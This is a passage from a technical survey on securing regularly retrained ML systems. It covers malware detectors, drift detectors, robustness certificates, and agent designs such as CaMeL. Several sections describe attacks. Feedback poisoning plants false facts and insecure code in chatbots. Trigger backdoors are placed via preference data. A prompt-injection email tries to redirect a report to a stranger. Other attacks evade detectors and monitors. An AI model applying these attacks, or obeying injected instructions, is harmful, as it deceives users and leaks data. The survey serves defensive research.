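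Recent tests in time order show that detectors for Windows malware also get clearly worse over time. In *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), the F1 score of a decision-tree detector trained on files from September 2019 and earlier fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. For nine months the detector missed less than 5% of malware from families it had trained on, but the rate then rose suddenly, to about 15% by the last two months. A company that watched it for only six months might have decided it didn't need retraining. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector based on EMBER's features scored 0.948 on files from mid-2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

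When Saul and colleagues retrained their malware detector every month, adding labels for 1% of the previous month's files, the average share of malware it caught rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

Less frequent retraining may be enough to keep a model accurate. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three policies for a neural network that classifies Android malware by family. Accuracy was 82% with no retraining, 97% with retraining on every batch and 95% with retraining only when a program detected drift. They tuned the models on the test files, so all three figures are probably too high.

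Another option is to use evidence that goes out of date more slowly. Saul and colleagues had a language model write detection rules based on what malware does when it runs, and combined them with the original detector and the language model's classifications. Without any retraining, the combination caught 96.4% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. But every file has to be test-run, which can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, 50,000 files a week would need about 25 test machines running continuously.

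### One weekly update

The weekly detector's company could run each update in eight steps. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | What an attacker can influence | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Which files arrive, and how many if the attacker opens extra accounts | Verify submitters, accept at most 50 files from each and record who sent what | Many new accounts submit similar files |
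| Select | Which files look unusual enough for an analyst to examine | Give analysts 250 files chosen by a drift detector and 250 random ones | The random files include malware that the drift detector ranked as normal |
| Label | What the antivirus engines see | Leave out the detector's own verdict and compare the engines' labels with the analysts' | The labels disagree more often than usual |
| Train | The model's parameters, through up to 1,000 files | Fix the code and settings, and start from fresh parameters | Leaving out the newest submitters' files changes verdicts on known malware |
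| Compare | Anything the tests leave out | Run the old and new versions on files that no outsider supplied | The new version misses malware that the old one caught, or flags more benign files |
| Release in stages | When to use a backdoor | Give the new version to 1% of customers for a day, with the old one running alongside | The two versions disagree unusually often |
| Monitor | Some of the files that customers receive | Track false alarms and confirmed misses for each malware family | One family starts getting through |
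| Roll back | How many past versions contain the damage | Keep earlier versions, with the data and code behind each | The restored version has the same backdoor |

Some of these checks catch accidents better than attacks. A staged release will expose a version that floods customers with false alarms, but an attacker with a backdoor can wait to use it until every customer has the new version. Analysts may also miss the poisoning, because about five of the 250 random files would be the attacker's, and in a backdoor attack each of those would be a harmless program with a correct label.

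Rolling back one version may not be enough. Suppose the company discovers a backdoor in week 10 and traces it to files from week 7. If it trained on those files again in weeks 8 and 9, it has to go back to the week 6 version and retrain without them. Until the retraining finishes, customers have a detector four weeks out of date.

### Attacks on drift detectors

A drift detector flags files unlike those the model trained on. Its output can determine which files analysts examine, so an attacker has to get past it as well as the malware classifier. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether one attack can get past both.

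The attacks targeted two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses a neural network to reduce each file to a short list of numbers, so that files of the same class are close together, and flags files that are far from the centre of every class. Transcendent measures how far a file is from the boundary between benign and malicious, and flags files that fit their predicted class poorly compared with the training files.

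The attacker knew 10% of the original training files, built substitute models from them and calculated a single change to apply to all malware. On Windows files, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features. An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the malware was not among the 500 most unusual files, which analysts would inspect.

Against the classifier alone, the attack's success rate on Windows files rose from 78% with the smallest change to 100% with the largest. Against the classifier and CADE together, large changes could succeed less often than moderate ones because they produced feature values unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent had less of this advantage. A very strange file can be far from the decision boundary on the benign side, so Transcendent may treat it as a typical benign file.

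In the poisoning test, the attacker added the same change to benign files, which kept their correct labels, and the company trained on them. With the largest change and 100 poisoned files, the classifier classified all the altered malware as benign, but it had also done so without poisoning. With the smallest change, 1,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate from 78% to 86%. On Android apps, 4,000 poisoned files raised it from 72% to 88%.

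Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack easier for CADE to detect. Its network has to keep different files distinguishable, and there was little room near the benign centre for many similar poisoned files. In one Windows test, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the altered malware's average distance from that centre. The distance did not grow in a larger version of the network, so a company should not rely on this effect.

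The inspection budget also favoured the defender, because the 500 inspected files were 8% of the new Windows files but would be only 1% of the weekly detector's 50,000 files.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, studied monitors that compare the classifier's scores for ordinary and altered malware. With very small changes, their basic attack raised no alarm, and a penalty on the size of the change made it even less visible. But the same results show that the attack achieved little. One of the measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of the two groups that score below it. It was 0.018 for the basic attack, so the attack can have let through at most an extra 1.8% of the malware. Larger changes evaded the classifier more often but also produced more drift.

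### Can an adaptive detector be made robust?

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a detector that adapts to new malware using few labels. It converts each program file into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new files. Each month for five months of 2024, the researchers retrained it on a fixed set of older files and 500 labelled new ones, then tested it on the next month's malware.

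The first attack, PGD, knew the model's parameters and changed every pixel of the image slightly. The second, MalGuise, could only query the model for scores. It edited the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code, so the malware still worked. As a defence, the researchers added attacked files to the training data. These averages cover false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%:

| Attacked files used in training | PGD success, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
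|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each defence worked only against the attack it was trained on. When PGD's budget rose to 8/255, the attack succeeded 76% of the time even against the defence trained on it.

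The MalGuise results matter more to a company that detects malware, because PGD changes the image without ensuring that a working program could produce it. Training on MalGuise versions of the new files more than halved that attack's success, added about half an hour to each update and hardly affected ordinary detection. Adding the older files as well made the detector almost useless.

The attacks' true success rates may be higher. To compare the defences fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. This left between 54 and 541 files per test, which were the ones the detectors recognised most confidently. Even without an attack, the best versions missed about 30% of the next month's malware.

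### Updates that lose malware the detector once caught

A model that trains only on new files tends to lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers can exploit this by releasing old malware again, with few or no changes.

Average accuracy can hide the fact that a retrained model misses files the old one caught. Suppose last week's version catches 9,000 of 10,000 known malicious files and the new one catches 9,200. The new version may catch 500 files that the old one missed, but miss 300 that the old one caught. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such errors negative flips. Attackers already have those 300 files and can use them again.

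Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019. When a neural network trained only on each new batch, an average of 3.2% of known malware went from caught to missed. Retraining on all the apps collected so far reduced this to 1.2%, but that may be impractical for a company that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day. Two methods designed to prevent forgetting did slightly worse than training on new apps alone, at 3.4% and 3.5%.

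The researchers then added a penalty for changing the previous version's outputs, with extra weight on files that the previous version had classified correctly. This cut the loss to 1.1% with almost no change in the share of malware caught. On the TESSERACT apps, the penalty reduced the loss from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

In a system under attack, the penalty could also preserve a backdoor. A poisoned version labels the attacker's harmless files correctly, so if those files stay in the training data, the penalty discourages the next version from labeling them differently. The company should therefore compare each new version against one it has good reason to trust.

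Storing old files for retraining has a similar risk. If the company adds 5,000 files from each of the past ten weeks and 2% of them are hostile, the attacker has 2,000 files in the training data instead of 1,000. Old files that analysts have checked are safer, although checking only their labels would not reveal a backdoor.

The comparison must also include benign files. *CITADEL* (2025) describes a regularly retrained Android detector that flagged more and more benign apps as malware. Because of this, it missed almost no malware, and a company that counted only missed malware would have thought the detector was improving.

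### A new certificate for every release

Retraining changes a model's weights, so certificates for the old version's individual predictions do not cover the new version, even on the same files. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can make a model vulnerable on individual inputs where the old version was robust.

With random noise or random deletion, the time needed to certify a release is

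number of files × copies per file × time per copy.

If the company certifies 2,000 test files using 10,000 random copies of each, and the model takes one millisecond per copy, certification takes 20 million runs, or 5.6 hours on one processor. Certifying all 50,000 weekly files would take 139 hours, nearly six days. Huang and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per file with random deletion. At that rate, 2,000 files would take 9.4 hours and 50,000 would take almost ten days.

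Certifying a random sample of files is enough for deciding whether to release a version. If 60% of a sample of 2,000 files have certificates, the true share is probably within about two percentage points of that. Certifying the files that customers will scan still requires a separate calculation for each one.

A certificate against poisoning requires more computation, because partition voting with 2,000 groups means training 2,000 new models every week. The certificate also doesn't cover the whole update if a drift detector trained on earlier files selects the new training files.

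### Change plans approved in advance

For regulated products, getting a new approval for every update could also take longer than the update itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need a new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

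A plan has three main parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The weekly detector is not a medical device, but a plan for it could follow the same structure:

- **Planned changes:** new parameters each week, with everything else unchanged.
- **Method for developing, testing and releasing them:** the eight steps above, with a numerical limit for each test.
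- **Assessment of their effects:** what a missed file or a false alarm would cost customers, and how the tests limit both.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised its own principles for such plans.

Approval in advance works well when the manufacturer controls the data, but if outsiders supply it, a poisoned update can still fit the plan, because it too consists of new parameters trained on 50,000 new files. The plan therefore needs rules for stopping an update. It could require the company to keep the old version if the new one misses more than 1% of the known malware that the old one detected, and to seek a new assessment if an attacker has exceeded the assumed budget.

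### Learning from chatbot users

Chatbot companies also retrain on data from strangers. Users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and preference tuning makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they approved. Users cannot write the answers themselves, which seems to limit the damage a hostile user can do.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a simple way around this. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails, then approves the false one whenever it appears. In their main tests, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Before the attack, the model chose false claims of this kind in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also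 included the question in the prompt.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The same amount of poison did not make it repeat the invented facts, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was easier to teach. The model left out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming answers, perhaps because it had already learned to write the code both with and without the check.

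The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. In the test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% before the attack to 73%. These were small open models, and a commercial service may filter feedback in ways the experiment did not.

A model that learns to prefer a bad answer does not always give it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models on preference data, 10% of which was poisoned to make them criticise AI when a prompt contained a trigger. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts one gave such answers 30% of the time and the other 7%.

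Most of the weekly procedure carries over to chatbots. The company can limit how many ratings it uses from each account and discard ratings of answers whose wording the user dictated. Before release, it should give the old and new versions the same open-ended questions and programming tasks and examine how their answers differ. A general knowledge test is not enough, because the models that Hillel and colleagues poisoned scored about as well on such a test as before.

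## Securing the system around a model that cannot be certified

Suppose the company behind the malware detector also gives its analysts an agent, which is a language model that can use tools. The agent reads suspicious files and customers' emails, and it can open documents, send messages and disconnect infected computers from the network. Its input can be any text, and it has billions of parameters, while the best verification tools still fail on many transformers with fewer than 100,000. No existing certificate covers what such an agent will do, so the company has to design the surrounding software to limit the harm when the model is fooled.

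### What researchers have certified for language models

Certification with random noise works on models of any size, so researchers have used it on safety filters, which decide whether a request is safe to answer. Earlier certificates cover only changes to text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that change a text and an image together. This matters because a picture and a caption can each be harmless but hateful when combined.

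In the main threat model, the attacker can add a few tokens to the end of the text and change the image by up to a given ℓ2 distance. If the filter classifies the original text and image together as unsafe, the certificate guarantees that it will still do so after any such change. The method makes 10,000 noisy copies of the input, with Gaussian noise on the image and a 25% chance of replacing each token at the end of the text with a random one. Each certificate holds with 99% probability. Separate certificates for the text and the image would not be enough, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change the joint decision.

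The filter flags an image as unsafe if the probability that a noisy copy looks unsafe is above about 1 in 22,000. This rule gives much larger certified radii than a majority vote. If half of the noisy copies look unsafe, for example, it certifies a radius of 3.9σ, where a majority vote would certify nothing. But the filter will also flag a harmless request if a tiny share of its noisy copies look unsafe, so a company should measure the false alarms before using it.

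The main test used 400 text-image pairs from a collection of hateful memes. The underlying filter, LLaVA-Guard, accepted each text and each image alone but rejected the two together. The averages below cover the 100 pairs for which at least one method could certify something.

| Noise added to | Certified ℓ2 change to the image | Certified number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
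| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two figures in the last row do not apply together, because the image radius of 3.76 allows for only one added token. Counting the other 300 combinations as zero lowers the average from 3.07 tokens to about 0.8. Certified accuracy was 38% with three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, and the method certified almost nothing with five or more added tokens.

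The results were worse when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text. The average certificate then covered 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two is often enough to reverse the filter's decision. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller certificates.

### Why a limit on changed words does not cover prompt injection

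These certificates start from an original text and cover every text within a few tokens of it. In prompt injection, the attacker often writes the whole email or web page, so there is no original to measure from. An attacker who adds to somebody else's text can easily add 50 tokens, which is more than the certificates cover.

The number of changed words is also a poor guide to meaning. "Send Dana the report" and "Our findings should go to her" can be the same request with no words in common, while adding "not" to an instruction reverses it. A limit on changed words high enough to allow free rewriting would include almost every possible text, and a filter that classified them all the same way would be useless.

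Even a perfect certificate for a filter would not cover the agent behind it, or stop hostile emails that the filter accepted in the first place. Many companies rely on filters that have no certificate, and many of these filters have failed under adaptive testing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts such heuristic methods, which only make an attack less likely to succeed, with deterministic ones, which enforce fixed rules whatever the model does.

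### Separating instructions from data

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the problem with an email assistant. A stranger can email the user instructions for the assistant to forward all of the user's mail to someone else. The assistant receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and it cannot reliably tell which to obey.

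In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind built on this idea in CaMeL, which it introduced in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together:

- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
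- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns only the values that the plan asks for, such as a date or an email address.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the plan, calls the tools, and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Policies are short functions that people write for the tools. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policy, which allows or denies the call after checking the values and their tags.

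Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan because the planner never reads it. It can still influence the values the plan uses, which the tags and policies exist to control.

### One email request, step by step

In this invented example, an analyst types "Send the report to the address in Dana's latest email." Dana works for the customer who submitted the file. Her email quotes a stranger's message, which contains hidden instructions to send the report to the stranger instead.

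| Step in the plan | Result | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch Dana's latest email | The full text | Outside the company, so untrusted | The analyst and Dana |
| 2. Ask the quarantined model for the address | An email address | The untrusted email | The analyst and Dana |
| 3. Open the report | The report | The company's own files | The analyst and Dana |
| 4. Send the report to the address | Depends on the policy | | |

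The planner writes all four steps before any model reads the email, so the hidden instructions cannot add a fifth. If they fool the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address, step 2 still succeeds, because the answer is a valid email address.

Before step 4, the interpreter runs the policy for sending email, which in this example allows a message if the user typed the recipient's address or if the recipient may already read everything in the message. The analyst did not type this address, and the stranger is not a permitted reader of the report, so the interpreter blocks the email. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also prompt the user to confirm such an action. If the quarantined model had returned Dana's address, the interpreter would have sent the report without prompting the user.

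Correct tags and a well-chosen policy kept the report from getting out, without anything in the process having to recognise the attack. A policy that checked only the format of the address would have let the report out, while one that rejected every address from an untrusted source would have blocked the legitimate request too.

### How many tasks still get done

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt-injection attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks. The simpler defences limit which tools the agent can use, mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's completion rate at 67%.

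CaMeL completed a smaller share of tasks in a later test. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49 of them (51%).

| Type of task | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Banking | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Travel | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Office work | 40 | 28 (70%) |

The comparison did not include an undefended agent, so the missing 49% cannot simply be attributed to the security measures. In 22 tasks, the plan was permitted but did not do what the user wanted, and a better planner would probably fix many of these. Ten of the 22 were travel tasks. In another 17 tasks, all involving messaging, banking or office work, both CaMeL and a second system that Nikolaou and colleagues were testing blocked the plan. A more capable model may help less there, because the policies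 would still block a well-written plan that used untrusted values in the wrong place.

If a person can approve a blocked action, the agent can continue the task. But an agent that asks for approval 100 times a day leaves much of the work to the user, even if it completes every task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore proposes judging these designs by the agent's autonomy as well as by completed tasks. Frequent requests also weaken security, because people start to approve them without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest basic checks for low-risk reading, quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

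### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the plan reaches it, so if the last of ten steps breaks a policy, the agent has already done the other nine. Checking single calls also cannot easily enforce rules about the whole plan, such as a security team's requirement that the agent close or escalate every incident ticket it opens.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, examines the plan before any tool runs:

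1. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, with every possible route from start to finish.
2. It marks which values come from untrusted sources at each point.
3. A model checker, a program that examines all the routes, tests them against the rules.
4. If a route breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that route and tries to repair the plan.

One rule for the assistant might be that it never disconnects a computer before a person approves. The researchers wrote seven such rules for a security team's agent, and one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the scores show which rules each system can handle, not how often either would stop a real attack.

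Checking a plan in advance can also catch a user's mistake. In one test, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval and isolate a computer, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan.

CaMeLoT cannot replace run-time checks, because some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, are unknown until the plan runs. It reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, and the other six depended on such facts. It also assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

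Other researchers have adapted the design to new kinds of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with groups of agents, where instructions planted in a database can pass from one agent to the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model split to agents that operate a computer. It restricts how the planner can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, rather than adding policies. The paper acknowledges that the split alone does not necessarily protect the values that pass through the plan.

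Copying only part of CaMeL's design may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control that checked an agent's shell commands against a policy based on the user's request, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model. The control left the attacks' success rate roughly unchanged across five models, each tested on 200 combinations of attack and task. The result does not apply to CaMeL itself, but a company that builds a similar shortcut should test it before claiming CaMeL's protection.

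### What the design leaves possible

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about small formal models of these agents. In one, an agent has access to private notes. If the agent uses two language models but no tags, the quarantined model can copy the notes into a reply, which the next step of the plan sends out. Adding CaMeL-style tags keeps the notes private however the quarantined model behaves. This property, called noninterference, means that changing the notes would not change anything the attacker can observe.

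The proof depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, those contents can reveal the notes. Showing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless. A company should therefore keep these contents out of any error message or log that outsiders can read. Each proof covers only one plan, so a different plan needs its own proof.

Tallam and Miller list other indirect leaks. How many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs and how long a step takes can all depend on secret data, even if no forbidden message leaves the system.

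CaMeL also does not check the text that the agent shows the user. Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of a suspicious file, and text inside the file causes the quarantined model to describe the file as harmless. The plan calls no dangerous tool, so no policy blocks the summary, and the analyst may release the file. An attacker can also corrupt values that a policy permits. An attacker who cannot redirect the report to a stranger might still put the wrong meeting time in a message to Dana.

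The planner trusts the user's request completely, so an analyst who pastes part of a hostile email into that request gives the attacker access to the planner. The design also trusts the output of some tools, and a mistake about which tools to trust would undermine every policy that relies on the tags. A company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain hundreds of policies, and inconsistencies between them can leave gaps.

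### Proving properties of the surrounding software

All of these protections run on ordinary software. If a flaw in the program that opens attachments lets a hostile file take over the computer, the attacker can bypass the interpreter and its policies. Formal verification can rule out particular flaws through a computer-checked proof that a program has a stated property.

This used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the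 following property for 239 of these test programs:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer. An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects always to hold at a certain point in the program. Testing could not cover every input of that size.

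*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A small program called a proof kernel checks each step, so nobody has to read the proofs, but people still have to read the property being proved and the description of the computer on which it is supposed to hold. That description covers a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. In October 2026 the security company Zellic announced a proof for a complete program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

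The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs do not cover problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware.

A library can also give a wrong answer without crashing. Ruling that out requires a fuller description of what the software should do, and the project used one in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published specification. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The interpreter's results matched those of the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million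 random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

The second case is especially relevant because CaMeL runs its plans in an interpreter for restricted Python. A similar proof for CaMeL's interpreter now looks feasible. It would have to show that every value keeps the right tags and that no tool call skips its policy, but it would not show that the policies are sensible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

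None of these proofs covers whether a model's answers are correct, because "malicious" has no exact definition, unlike "does not crash". Even if engineers proved that the software running a neural network performs every multiplication correctly, the network could still give the wrong answer. If the company verified every library around its detector, a hostile file could no longer crash the unpacker, but the detector might still label it benign.

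## Checking what a robustness certificate covers

A supplier can call a model "provably robust" based on a valid proof that covers neither the attackers the buyer faces nor the program the buyer will run. Someone evaluating the claim can usually find such gaps without redoing the mathematics, by comparing what was proved with how the model will be used.

### Is the certified label correct?

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. A detector that labels every file benign would have a certificate for every file, against changes of any size, and would catch no malware. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a similar classifier that gives one class 75% of the votes on every input. They argue that today's guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security.

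Useful models can also have certificates for wrong predictions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that randomized smoothing certified predictions for 70% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labeled. A fifth of the certified predictions were wrong even without an attack. The share of predictions with a certificate includes these mistakes, so a buyer should ask the supplier for certified accuracy, which counts only certified predictions that are correct.

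An input can also carry a certificate after a successful attack. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed this with large changes to images, and *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) showed it with changes that are harder to see. In one example from the 2026 paper, an ImageNet photo had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4, the smoothed classifier gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23.

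Both certificates can be true, because two inputs with different labels only have to be as far apart as the sum of their radii. Here that sum is 1.63, and the two photos are 4 apart. Vo and colleagues write that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced", but they warn against treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that a certificate gives no information about whether somebody has attacked the input. That is true if attackers can make changes of any size. A certificate does help against attackers with a limited budget if the company follows the procedure Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, which is to certify each input as it arrives and abstain unless the radius is at least as large as the budget.

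Suppose the budget is 1.0 and a photo arrives with the label "harmless" and a radius of 1.23. Apart from the small chance that the certificate is invalid, every possible original within 1.0 of the photo has the same label, so an attacker within the budget cannot have changed the label. If "harmless" is wrong, the model would have made the same mistake on the original. The photo that Vo and colleagues altered would also pass this check, but only because their change was four times the budget.

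A certificate calculated on the received file has to cover the reverse of the attacker's edits. If the attacker inserted material into the original file, deleting that material recovers the original, so the certificate has to cover deletions. A certificate that covers only insertions would not show what label the original had.

### Does the norm match the attack?

A certificate in one norm covers only small changes in some others. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion for an input with d values. If q is larger than p, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq changes up to

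r × d^(1/q − 1/p).

A certificate that covers ℓp changes up to r also covers ℓq changes up to r if q is smaller than p. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by 388, the square root of the number of values in the picture. The table gives the results in brightness levels out of 255.

| Certificate | Change covered when every value may change | Change covered when only one value may change |
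|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.3 levels | 127 levels |
| ℓ2, radius 1.91 | 1.3 levels | Any |
| ℓ2, radius 12.2 | 8 levels | Any |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |

An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 0.5, which many papers use for their headline result, does not cover raising every value by one level. The ℓ∞ certificate instead fails to cover changing a single value by nine levels.

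The buyer also needs to know the brightness scale. A radius of 1.0 covers changes 255 times smaller on a scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1.

Some harmless-looking changes are large in every norm. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel switches a column of 224 pixels, with three colour values each, between black and white. The ℓ2 norm of that change is √672, or about 26, and its ℓ∞ norm is the full brightness range. No certificate in the table covers the change, although a person would hardly notice it.

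Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, accept that real attackers do not limit themselves to changes that are small in an ℓp norm, but defend ℓp certificates as a minimum requirement. A model that changes its answer after a tiny change to the pixels is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. That is a good reason to reject a model that fails the test, but it does not show that a model that passes is secure.

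### How often may a certificate be wrong?

At the usual failure probability of 0.001 for each prediction, a million certificates computed using random noise could include up to about 1,000 invalid ones on average. The malware detector, which checks 50,000 files a week, could issue up to 50 invalid certificates a week on average. The actual numbers may be much lower.

A stricter setting reduces the certified radius only slightly. To keep the chance of any invalid certificate in a million predictions below 1%, the company can set the failure probability to 0.01 divided by a million, or 10⁻⁸. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies that all agree, the radius falls from 1.91 under the research setting to 1.78. A supplier with a high-volume product therefore has little reason to keep the research setting.

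Repeated attempts can also matter. If the system draws new noise each time, an attacker who submits the same file 1,000 times gets 1,000 chances at a wrong result. Storing the first result for each file stops exact copies from getting a new draw, but the attacker can change one irrelevant byte and try again, so a low failure probability is the safer protection.

Some guarantees apply only to an average over many inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a test that needs little computation, which they calibrate on a set of ordinary, unlabelled inputs. Their guarantee limits how often the test passes an input whose label an attacker has changed. In the main ImageNet experiment, the limit was 5% of all inputs. Certifying a picture took one run of the network instead of 1,950, plus 50 runs to choose the label. The method certified 56% of pictures, compared with 70%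 under full sampling.

A 5% limit on a test's average failure rate still allows the failures to be concentrated in one group of inputs. If one malware family makes up 3% of the files, the test could wrongly approve every file in it and still meet the limit. The buyer should therefore ask whether the failure rate applies to each input or to an average. The guarantee also requires the calibration inputs to come from the same distribution as the unattacked inputs the detector receives in use. New malware differs from old malware, so last year's files would not be a valid calibration set for this year's detector.

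### Does the running program match the proof?

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the format cannot store 16,777,217, while in a 64-bit format it gives 1. Changing the order to 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both. A network adds thousands of numbers in every layer, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

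*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to verified claims. Rounding can also affect the program that calculates the certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes certified radii that rounding made slightly too large, and attacks that succeeded inside them.

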